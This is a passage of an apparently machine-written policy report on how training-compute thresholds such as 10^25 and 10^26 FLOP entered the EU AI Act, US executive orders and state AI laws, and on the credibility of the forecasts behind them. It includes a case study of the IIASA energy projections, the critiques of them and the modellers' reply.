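# Credibility, re-endorsement and revision of model-based forecasts used to set regulatory thresholds

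## Regulatory thresholds and the forecasts behind them

Several governments impose extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26. Governments choose these thresholds before they know which models will exist, so the case for any particular number depends on estimates of how much computation past models used and projections of how many future models will exceed the threshold and what they will be able to do. Many of the inputs are uncertain, but regulators still have to decide when to rely on these forecasts, reaffirm them or revise them.

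### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speedometer reading.

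*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the NVIDIA A100, an AI training chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One chip running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 chips running at full rated speed for a week, or 3,700 for 100 days. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

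Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and excluding staff and experiments. They also report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold about every twenty months. A threshold that only the largest models reach when legislators write it may therefore be far below the largest models by the time regulators enforce it.

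Regulators would rather classify models by danger than by training compute, but capability tests need a finished model, and some duties have to apply earlier. For example, a developer should secure a valuable model against theft during training. Compute can be used to decide which models these early duties cover because developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the total beforehand from the model's design and the amount of training data. It is also easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing the data or the design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will get a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

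Compute is a convenient measure but an imprecise one. It correlates with loss (the model's error in training or testing), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but all of these links are loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues agree and add that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

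### From estimate to legal duty

A training run leads to a legal duty in five steps: a raw estimate of compute, a projection model, a published figure, a legal threshold and the duties themselves. People exercise judgement at each step.

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, calculates compute from model size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and training time, where developers disclose them. Where it has neither pair of figures, it infers compute from scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. In a list from about mid-2025, it judged that 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP and named 22 more that it thought were below that level but could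 not confidently rule out.

A single decision about an entry can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. The developer of Inflection-2.5 had reported using 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless entered 1.0 × 10^25, because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

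Deciding which computation to count also takes judgement. A recital of the AI Act includes computation used for later fine-tuning and for producing synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it.

A projection model extends such estimates into future years, and its builders must decide which trends to continue. Epoch AI faced this choice in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), because the yearly number of notable models with known compute had slipped since 2021. It attributed most of the decline to late and missing data and, in its median scenario, extended the longer trend of 18 per cent growth a year. That reading is defensible, but a modeller who treated the decline as real would get a lower count.

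A headline number can omit a forecast's range and definitions. Epoch AI's headline forecast was over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the median of scenarios that ranged from about 60 to more than 500. It counted only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise prominent, whereas a legal threshold also applies to obscure models.

Legislators choose the legal threshold. Heim and Koessler break that choice into questions that depend on each other: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require above that value. A forecast can help answer some of these questions, but it cannot settle how many harmless models a society should burden to catch a dangerous one. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point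 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The article also lets the European Commission designate models itself and amend the threshold.

Providers above the EU line must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Heim and Koessler would attach lighter and more reversible requirements to a crude metric such as compute, and reserve costly ones for models that capability tests have singled out.

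A forecast may come after the threshold it is used to assess. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and Epoch AI published its projected count in May 2025. That projection can inform a decision to keep or move the 10^25 threshold, but it played no part in the original choice.

### Threshold, count and capability

A compute threshold is a policy choice, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. Treating it as a prediction causes much confusion. A model-count forecast is a claim about how many models will exceed a given threshold by a given date, and a capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Either forecast can be right while the other is wrong.

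The two forecasts can also support moving a threshold in opposite directions. As chips get cheaper and investment grows, more models cross a fixed threshold, including those of smaller developers. This is a reason to raise it, and a regulator who has only the count forecast will see only reasons of this kind. But training methods are also improving, so the same compute produces more capable models. Epoch AI cites estimates of this progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years at those rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP would match one that used between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, which supports lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler list both considerations and conclude that it is not obvious which way the threshold should move.

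Legislators and regulators may also use forecasts for different purposes. A legislator may use one to choose a threshold, such as one that would still cover only a handful of well-funded developers in five years. A regulator may use one to plan staffing. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would need either more capacity to keep a fixed threshold or a threshold that changes with the technology. An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Epoch AI's project support and input.

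Critics of a threshold may use a forecast to argue for change. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. By April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) had reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, though the Commission had not committed to one.

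Even Epoch AI's lowest scenario supports the argument that a fixed threshold will cover many more models by 2030. A hiring plan needs a more precise forecast, so the almost ninefold gap between Epoch AI's lowest and highest scenarios is a serious problem for that use.

### Terms for testing and changing a forecast

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrodiction | Running a forecasting model on past years and comparing its output with what is already known | Epoch AI applied its method to earlier years and judged it fairly effective even five years ahead |
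| Out-of-sample test | Comparing a forecast with outcomes that nobody used to build it | An analyst checks a count published in 2025 against the models that developers release in 2026 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changing a model's inputs to see how far its output moves | Epoch AI compared the spread of compute across models in 2010 with that in 2017; the choice could change its counts up to twofold |
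| Re-endorsement | A body's renewed statement, or tacit decision, that an earlier number or forecast remains fit for use, whether or not anyone has recalculated it | A regulator reviews a threshold and leaves it where it is |
| Revision | A change to the number, to the model behind it or to the legal use made of it | Epoch AI cut its median cost for the largest training cluster of 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion after a check on electricity demand |

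A retrodiction is weaker evidence than it appears if the modellers already knew the past outcomes and built the model with them in mind. Re-endorsements also need careful interpretation, because a number may be unchanged after a new calculation or because nobody checked it.

### Credibility, accuracy and what a test can establish

A forecast is credible if the people who must act on it are willing to rely on it, whether or not it later proves accurate. An official planning for 2030 must judge credibility years before anyone can measure accuracy, and has to go by other signs: an open method, a good record, the publisher's standing, and other agencies' use of the same figure. Some of these signs are evidence of accuracy, but others, especially use by other agencies, can grow without any new evidence. Acting on a forecast may also change the outcome. Epoch AI left the effect of regulation out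 of its projections, and if developers keep their training runs just below a legal threshold, the count above it will be lower than projected even if the underlying trend was right.

The best-known argument about how far testing can justify reliance on a model comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry that government agencies were using to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. Agencies and their contractors called their models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and her colleagues objected that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. Unlike a mathematical proof, a model of a natural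 system cannot meet this standard, because its inputs are incompletely known and its measurements already contain assumptions.

Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If rain would keep a man at home, finding him at home does not prove that it is raining. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other out unnoticed. For example, a count forecast that assumed too much investment and too few developers could give the right total for 2026 but be badly wrong by 2030. A mismatch with the data shows that something is wrong, but often does not show which assumption is wrong.

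Models can still be confirmed to varying degrees. A greater number and variety of successful comparisons with data makes it more probable that a model's basic conception is sound. Oreskes and colleagues were sceptical of one popular check, in which modellers tune a model on half of the data and "verify" it on the other half. The second comparison usually fails, so the modellers adjust the model again, and the reserved data become part of the tuning. Comparing forecasts with later outcomes is a harder test. They also cite a review of five studies that revisited groundwater models after the predicted period had arrived, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Five cases from one field are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

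The paper says the same limits apply to many economic models, a group that includes a projection built on investment and chip prices. Models are still useful, according to the paper, above all for sensitivity analysis, which shows where better data would help most. The paper does not excuse regulators from testing their models, and it cites *Ohio v. EPA*, in which a US federal appeals court held the government liable because it had not tried to check the reliability of a model behind emission limits for power plants.

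Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists treated validation as essential and others as impossible, partly because they meant different things by the word. One team working on nuclear waste had conceded that nobody can validate a model and then defined validation as "a process of building confidence", which this report calls credibility. Under a stricter definition, a model is valid if it is accurate enough for a stated purpose, which a regulator can test. Oreskes and colleagues also addressed this definition, noting that someone still has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

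## The legislative record: how 10^25 and 10^26 became legal thresholds

Most AI laws with a compute threshold set it at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The EU settled on the lower figure in December 2023, and federal and state lawmakers in the United States have used the higher one since October of that year. Statutes, recitals (the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) and official notes can show what reasons lawmakers gave for these numbers, but they may omit the bargaining that settled a disputed figure. They also cannot establish whether a model just above a threshold is more dangerous than one just below it. Explanations that appeared a year or more after a decision are weaker evidence of why lawmakers made it, because they may rely on facts that nobody knew at the time.

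### Executive Order 14110

By spring 2023 AI companies were suggesting compute thresholds themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI, whose leaders proposed a threshold for capability or for resources such as compute, and Microsoft, which thought a compute threshold might be the best option then available. In July a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave a figure as an illustration. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the EU's political agreement, the paper described a "simple approach" of treating any foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) as potentially dangerous above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP".

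Less than four months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order containing the same number. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Compute is not part of this definition, but appears later, where the order instructs the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models developers must report and to update the criteria regularly. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. They had to disclose their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of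 their safety tests.

The order contains no explanation for either number. It also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, so the drafters may have chosen the two figures to fit together.

Another part of the order told Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train models that could help with malicious hacking, and the interim threshold was again 10^26. Nothing in the order suggests that the risks from hacking and biological weapons begin at the same amount of compute.

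No known general-purpose model had reached the order's 10^26 threshold, so the order mainly concerned models that did not yet exist. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that 10^26 is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model in 2023, which implies about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the first run above the threshold would come about 14 months after GPT-4. The biological threshold was much closer to the compute already in use, and one known model appeared to exceed it.

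Commentators later proposed reasons for the thresholds that the order had not given. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from October 2024, argues that such thresholds exist to catch "anticipated" risks, from capabilities that models lack today but may soon develop. On this view, regulators should set a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the expected compute of its successor, then raise it if tests of the new generation find nothing dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues link the lower biological threshold to the danger of small specialised models. They cite MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers reversed its goal. Both explanations are consistent with the order, and the White House may have reasoned the same way, but they are outsiders' reconstructions. The order itself presented the numbers as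 temporary.

### The EU's choice of 10^25

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and law enforcement. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that approach look incomplete, because one model could now serve thousands of purposes. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) describes how the two legislative bodies responded. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The European Parliament wanted to put duties on the underlying foundation models before anyone built them into a product.

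Negotiators turned to compute late in this dispute. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, they considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25. The highest option was 100,000 times the lowest, and the choice largely determined how many developers the law would reach. Pistillo and colleagues later counted over 200 models at 10^23 or above, so a threshold near the bottom of the range would have covered hundreds, while one at the top would have covered none. The Commission's impact assessment, published with its 2021 proposal, came too early to compare these options.

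The European Commission gave the clearest contemporary reason for the 10^25 threshold in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers dated 11 December, three days after the political agreement. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The Commission considered extra duties reasonable because nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough and the models could pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). It called FLOP a "first proxy" for capability and said the threshold could move up or down.

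The Commission based this reasoning on which models existed in 2023. It cited no test or estimate showing that danger begins at 10^25, and the word "likely" shows that it was unsure whether one of its two examples exceeded the threshold. It made the precautionary argument that developers should examine the newest models most closely because they are the least understood. That justifies a threshold near the largest existing models, but it does not favour 10^25 over 8 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25, either of which would also have covered GPT-4.

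The Act explains why it uses training compute, but not why the threshold has the exact value it does. Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations". It then calls for an "initial threshold", which Article 51 sets.

A developer above the threshold can rebut the classification by showing that its model does not present systemic risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this with the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which large online platforms can contest their designation as "gatekeepers", and suggests that legislators included the right to rebut because so little was known about the risks. This right limits the harm to developers if the threshold is too low. If the threshold is too high, the Commission can still designate a model below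 it as presenting systemic risks.

The same analysis points out a mismatch with the July 2023 paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues linked their example of 10^26 to "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The EU adopted the paper's method but attached a number ten times lower to "high-impact capabilities". It is unclear whether the two phrases mean the same thing or why the lower number suits the second.

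Cost became part of the official explanation only afterwards. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and that a handful of companies developed such models. The cost came from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate, so that figure cannot have influenced the negotiators in December 2023. They may have had another figure in mind, but the December explanation does not mention one.

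Another estimate made the threshold look less exclusive. In March 2024, Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimated the cost of training runs at both thresholds. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer that such laws regulate. He assumed that NVIDIA's newest chip, the H100, would run at 40 per cent of its rated speed and cost $2 an hour. At 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million, close to Heim and Koessler's figure. Clark then added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, which gave $10.4 million for the EU threshold and $104 million for the American one.

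Clark concluded that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when drafting the law. He thought few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral had already exceeded 10^25. His prices assumed bulk discounts and low-precision arithmetic, so many developers would have paid more. Even so, his calculation shows that much smaller companies could already afford to reach the threshold three months after it was chosen to capture the two leading models.

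### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Pistillo and colleagues record that it originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

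On Clark's figures, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so the two tests for new models almost coincided. As computing became cheaper, a developer could have exceeded 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stayed outside the law. The bill's effective compute threshold would have risen without any vote or new forecast. On the same figures, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $31 million, so the compute test would at first have decided most fine-tuning cases.

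The cost test addressed the worry that a fixed threshold would gradually catch smaller companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the passage Transformer quotes, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected to the kind of measure, so moving the threshold to 10^25 or 10^27 would not have met his objection.

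Transformer replied that compute should be used as Heim and Koessler would use it, only to choose which models to test. It added that requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would burden start-ups most, but conceded that a dangerous model below the threshold could escape testing. This reply answers Newsom's objection only if crossing the compute threshold does not itself trigger heavy legal duties.

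### The export rule and the later state laws

The 10^26 threshold returned to federal policy in January 2025, when the Commerce Department used it to identify "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on advanced chips and AI models, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Under the executive order, 10^26 had determined which developers must send the government information, whereas under the framework it determined which models companies could freely export. A mistaken threshold does much more harm in an export control than in a reporting rule, so an export threshold may need a stronger justification.

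California then passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after his veto. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must report to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test concerns a company's ability to bear these duties. Revenue is no better a measure of danger than compute cost, and the test exempts a small developer from the heaviest duties even if its model is very large.

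New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10^26 for training compute and $100 million for compute cost, the same as SB 1047. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes training compute as the most common way for laws to define frontier models.

| Instrument | Compute test | Other tests | Outcome |
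|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | None in the interim rule for models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10^25 | The Commission can designate other models by capability or reach | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
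| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | Only models with unpublished weights | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, later amended) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

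In May 2026 the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the EU's 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

### Copying or independent choice

Five of the six instruments in the table use 10^26. Their agreement would be some reason to trust the number if each set of lawmakers had examined the evidence and arrived at it separately. If later lawmakers copied it, the five uses are little more evidence for the number than the first use alone, which had no published reason.

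The wording of SB 1047 and SB 53 suggests that their drafters copied the threshold from the executive order, which covered models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same phrase when Wiener introduced it three months after the order, and SB 53 uses it too. But drafters often borrow language, and they may still have checked the number.

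There is also a good case that the White House and Wiener chose 10^26 independently. Lawmakers tend to pick whole powers of ten, and there were only six of those in the range that the EU negotiators considered, so some agreement is likely by chance. For example, the executive order used 10^23 for biological models, and the Commission's guidelines use it for an unrelated purpose, to help decide whether a model that generates language counts as general-purpose. In late 2023 or early 2024, anyone who wanted to exempt every existing model and cover the next generation would have looked for the first round number above GPT-4's 2 × 10^25, which is 10^26.

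Officials did not always reuse the executive order's number. The EU chose a lower one five weeks after the order. Pistillo and colleagues report that when the Commerce Department proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, it said only that the criteria might include compute above "a specified quantity".

The later laws are harder to explain as fresh choices. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the largest training run would have risen from 2 × 10^25 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to about 6 × 10^26 by September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. A threshold just above the largest existing model would then have been 10^27. California's legislators may reasonably have wanted to cover models already in use. But then 10^26 would have been used to exempt existing models in 2023 and to cover them in 2025, and separate analyses for such different purposes are unlikely to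 have produced the same number.

The number also became more permanent as it spread. In the executive order, 10^26 was a stopgap. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now use 10^26 to define a frontier model in statute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, warns that more efficient training may make such definitions unsustainable. Legislators would then have to amend every statute that uses the number.

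A state can still have a legitimate reason to copy another state's threshold. Developers that operate in both California and New York can comply more easily if the two laws cover the same models, and Hochul presented the RAISE Act as creating a common benchmark with California's law. But New York's decision adds no evidence about how dangerous a model trained with 10^26 operations is.

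## A case study: the IIASA energy projections

A number can seem better supported after passing through a computer model, much as it can after passing from one law to another. One of the best-documented examples comes from energy policy. Between 1973 and 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, projected the world's energy supply fifty years ahead and pressed its conclusions on governments. Two researchers at the institute then examined the projections and the claims made for them, and the modellers replied in print.

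### The study and its models

IIASA began the study in the year of the first oil price shock, and more than 140 scientists from 20 countries worked on it. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, put the effort at over 225 person-years and the research budget at about $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, came out in 1981.

The report described two main scenarios for 1980 to 2030, a High scenario with fast economic growth and a Low scenario with slower growth. The team divided the world into seven regions and used three linked computer models. MEDEE-2 estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, growth and lifestyles. MESSAGE calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand, within limits on how fast each region could extract fuel and build power stations. IMPACT estimated the capital, labour, land and materials that this supply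 would need. In the published diagram, the results from IMPACT fed back to correct the economic assumptions, and the cycle repeated until all the parts were consistent.

*Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) summarises IIASA's main conclusions, which were that the world had to start moving at once to fast breeder reactors (which produce more nuclear fuel than they use), large central solar plants and synthetic fuels made from coal. In both scenarios, nuclear power supplied about 23 per cent of the world's energy in 2030. Keepin calculated that this would require completing a 1,000-megawatt reactor every four to six days for fifty years.

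Wolf Häfele, who led the study, called such conclusions "robust" and presented them in many speeches and articles. He argued that with so many scientists involved it was "impossible for us to hold an extreme one-sided view". Wynne recorded that a US congressman said the study had "changed our image of the world", and that later analyses of energy and climate used it as their frame of reference. Häfele said that it had shaped policy discussions inside several governments. These responses show that people outside IIASA treated the projections as more than one team's opinion, though they do not prove that any government built a reactor because of the study.

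### The black-box test

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models, but dropped that work to investigate problems he had found in them. He ignored the equations and compared the inputs of the whole set of models with its outputs. For each fuel, he used the input data to draw a rough projection by hand, which he called a "scenariette", and then plotted the published scenario on top of it.

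Keepin's treatment of oil in the region that included Western Europe and Japan illustrates his method. The modellers had assigned the region 17.48 terawatt-years of oil at about $12 a barrel and another 3.3 terawatt-years at about $20. (A terawatt-year is the energy from a trillion watts running for a year.) They had set a ceiling on extraction for each five-year period. Keepin assumed that the region would extract its cheapest oil at the ceiling rate until it ran out, around 2020, and then move to the next category. For imports, he copied the modellers' ceiling. He made no allowance for prices rising as oil became scarce, yet the scenario's figures matched his curves almost exactly.

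In the High scenario for the same region, the ceiling on domestic coal extraction rose from 550 gigawatt-years per year in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015, and the model's output followed that ceiling through 2030.

For electricity, he ranked the technologies by cost and added them in that order, each up to its limit, until they met demand. Hydroelectric power came first at $85 per kilowatt-year in 1975 dollars, followed by conventional nuclear reactors at $136, fast breeders at $143 and coal at $152 to $154. Most of the limits came from one equation:

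y(t) = γ × y(t−1) + g

Here y(t) is the maximum capacity of one technology that a region can add each year in period t, γ is a growth factor, and g is the amount it can add in the first period. Because γ was always greater than 1, permitted construction grew exponentially. The modellers chose γ, g and the starting date, and used the same values for all the developed regions. In the High scenario the model's results matched Keepin's stack of limits until 2010. They diverged slightly after 2015, because the model included a penalty for leaving coal plants idle. The steep rise of the breeder in the published graphs therefore came mainly from the chosen values of γ, g and the starting date.

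MESSAGE is a linear programme, which finds the cheapest option that satisfies a set of limits. If the limits are so tight that they allow only one energy mix, there is nothing to optimise. One of the modellers had said that this was effectively true of many of the scenarios. The larger cycle did not work as drawn either. The full report acknowledged that the link from IMPACT back to the demand model existed only "in theory". Shortages of capital, labour or materials therefore could not alter the scenarios.

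Keepin tested only the supply side and took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels from the study. He praised its data collection and several of its other parts. His finding about supply is strong, because anyone with the same input tables and a calculator can repeat it.

### Testing the claim of robustness

A projection that repeats its inputs could still be trustworthy if reasonable changes to those inputs made little difference. The second half of the appraisal was a sensitivity analysis, beginning with uranium. The modellers assumed that when a region had used up its cheap uranium, the price would jump from $66 to $110 per kilogram. That raised the cost of conventional reactors' electricity from $136 to $146 per kilowatt-year. In the region that included Western Europe and Japan, the price jumped in 2005, making electricity from breeders, at $143, about 2 per cent cheaper than electricity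 from conventional reactors. From then on, the scenario contained as many breeders as the limits allowed, while conventional reactors declined.

The date of the jump depended on how much cheap uranium there was, which nobody knew well. The modellers had classed 1.6 per cent of Latin America's uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that if the share were 8.7 per cent, the jump would come after 2030 in the Low scenario and the region would build no breeders.

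His most dramatic result concerned the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 per cent and the limit on coal extraction by what he described as 7 per cent. In the Low scenario, coal's share of electricity in 2030 then rose from 8 to 85 per cent, and the nuclear share fell from 77 per cent to zero. A 16 per cent rise in nuclear costs was quite plausible. By 1982 the real costs of both coal and nuclear electricity had more than doubled from the study's figures, and in most countries investment costs were rising faster for nuclear plants than for coal plants.

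The IIASA report included a test that doubled the cost of every kind of electricity generation, and demand for electricity fell by only 8 per cent. But doubling all the costs leaves the technologies in the same order by cost, and that order determined the energy mix. IIASA researchers had already found this weakness in an extended prototype of the supply model, reporting in 1975 that a technology's share of supply could range from zero to more than 70 per cent as costs varied. The final report did not discuss that result.

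In the journal version of his paper, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin concluded that the IIASA study's findings came from opinion rather than "objective robust analysis".

### Models as a source of authority

Brian Wynne, a colleague at IIASA, at first thought it only mildly interesting that some energy models contributed very little. He changed his mind when the response was that everyone in the field already knew this and that Keepin was naive to make a fuss. Wynne compared that response with the study's publications and with what other experts believed. One publication said that the scenarios "were derived by using a linked set of models and procedures", but elsewhere members of the project called them "a partial exercise with numbers". Other experts were surprised by how little the models had contributed.

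Wynne argued that the models served more as symbols of authority than as technical tools. A formal model is supposed to correct the biases that people bring to its inputs. The IIASA models left those biases in place, but formal models had become "a necessary badge of credibility" in policy analysis. He also distinguished iteration, in which modellers follow fixed rules to correct each round of inputs using the previous result, from re-running, in which they change the inputs and try again until the result seems satisfactory. The published diagram showed iteration, but according to Wynne the team had produced the scenarios by re-running. Re-running can be a sensible way to work, but outsiders cannot tell which inputs the modellers changed or why.

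Wynne found two contradictory images of science in the study's statements about itself. In one, science has authority because its data and reasoning are open, so any competent person can test them. In the other, science is a craft. Experts acquire judgement through long training and cannot fully explain it, so outsiders have to trust them and their institutions. Scientists who appeal to openness must let others check their work, and those who appeal to craft need a record that justifies trust. The IIASA team presented its work as the "factual basis" of the energy problem, which fits the first image, but answered criticism by appealing to the second. In Wynne's view, the team wanted the benefits of both images without meeting these requirements.

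Wynne's argument is harder to check than Keepin's arithmetic, because a large project makes many statements to different audiences and some inconsistency is normal. Wynne accepted that judgement is unavoidable in policy analysis and that IIASA was not unusually at fault. He asked only that modellers say which conclusions come from the model and which come from their own judgement.

### The modellers' reply

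Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in a working paper, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), objecting that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. Physicists use models to predict from known laws, and economists use them to extend trends over a few years. The IIASA team had used its models to keep a large set of assumptions about several possible futures consistent with one another. A rebuttal also appeared in the journal *Policy Sciences* as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?* (1984).

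Häfele and Rogner saw nothing wrong with results that followed the limits, because most of the work had gone into setting them. For coal in the region that included Western Europe, specialists had to estimate how much each country could produce, keep Australian and South African coal separate from Europe's, and consider whether ports could handle the imports. The remaining calculation was easy, but in their view Keepin could do it by hand only because others had prepared the inputs. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem", they wrote. They also regarded the tightness of the limits as a finding in itself, because it meant the world had little room for manoeuvre.

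They pointed out that the report had never claimed the cycle of models was formally closed. They argued that the energy sector was so small compared with the rest of the economy that the missing feedback would have revealed little. The team had connected the models using informal judgement, which they considered "a virtue, not a vice".

They accepted that breeders became only slightly cheaper than conventional reactors, but they included breeders because, by the study's estimates, uranium could sustain conventional reactors until 2020 or 2030 and not much longer. A scenario without breeders might have looked cheap up to 2030 and then left the world short of fuel. The case for breeders therefore rested on the study as a whole, including its separate research on resources.

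Häfele and Rogner's criticism was most effective against Keepin's North American test. They entered the changes he had described into MESSAGE, and nuclear power did not disappear. The discrepancy came from his "7 per cent", which he had calculated from the total coal available over fifty years. For 2030 itself, he had raised the limit by almost 40 per cent, from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatt-years. Even with that much coal, their re-run left 17 gigawatts of nuclear output.

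| Electricity in the US and Canada in 2030, Low scenario (average output in gigawatts) | Published scenario | Re-run with nuclear costs up 16% and the coal limit up 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 52 | 382 |
| Conventional nuclear | 190 | 123 |
| Fast breeders | 301 | 37 |
| All nuclear | 491 | 160 |

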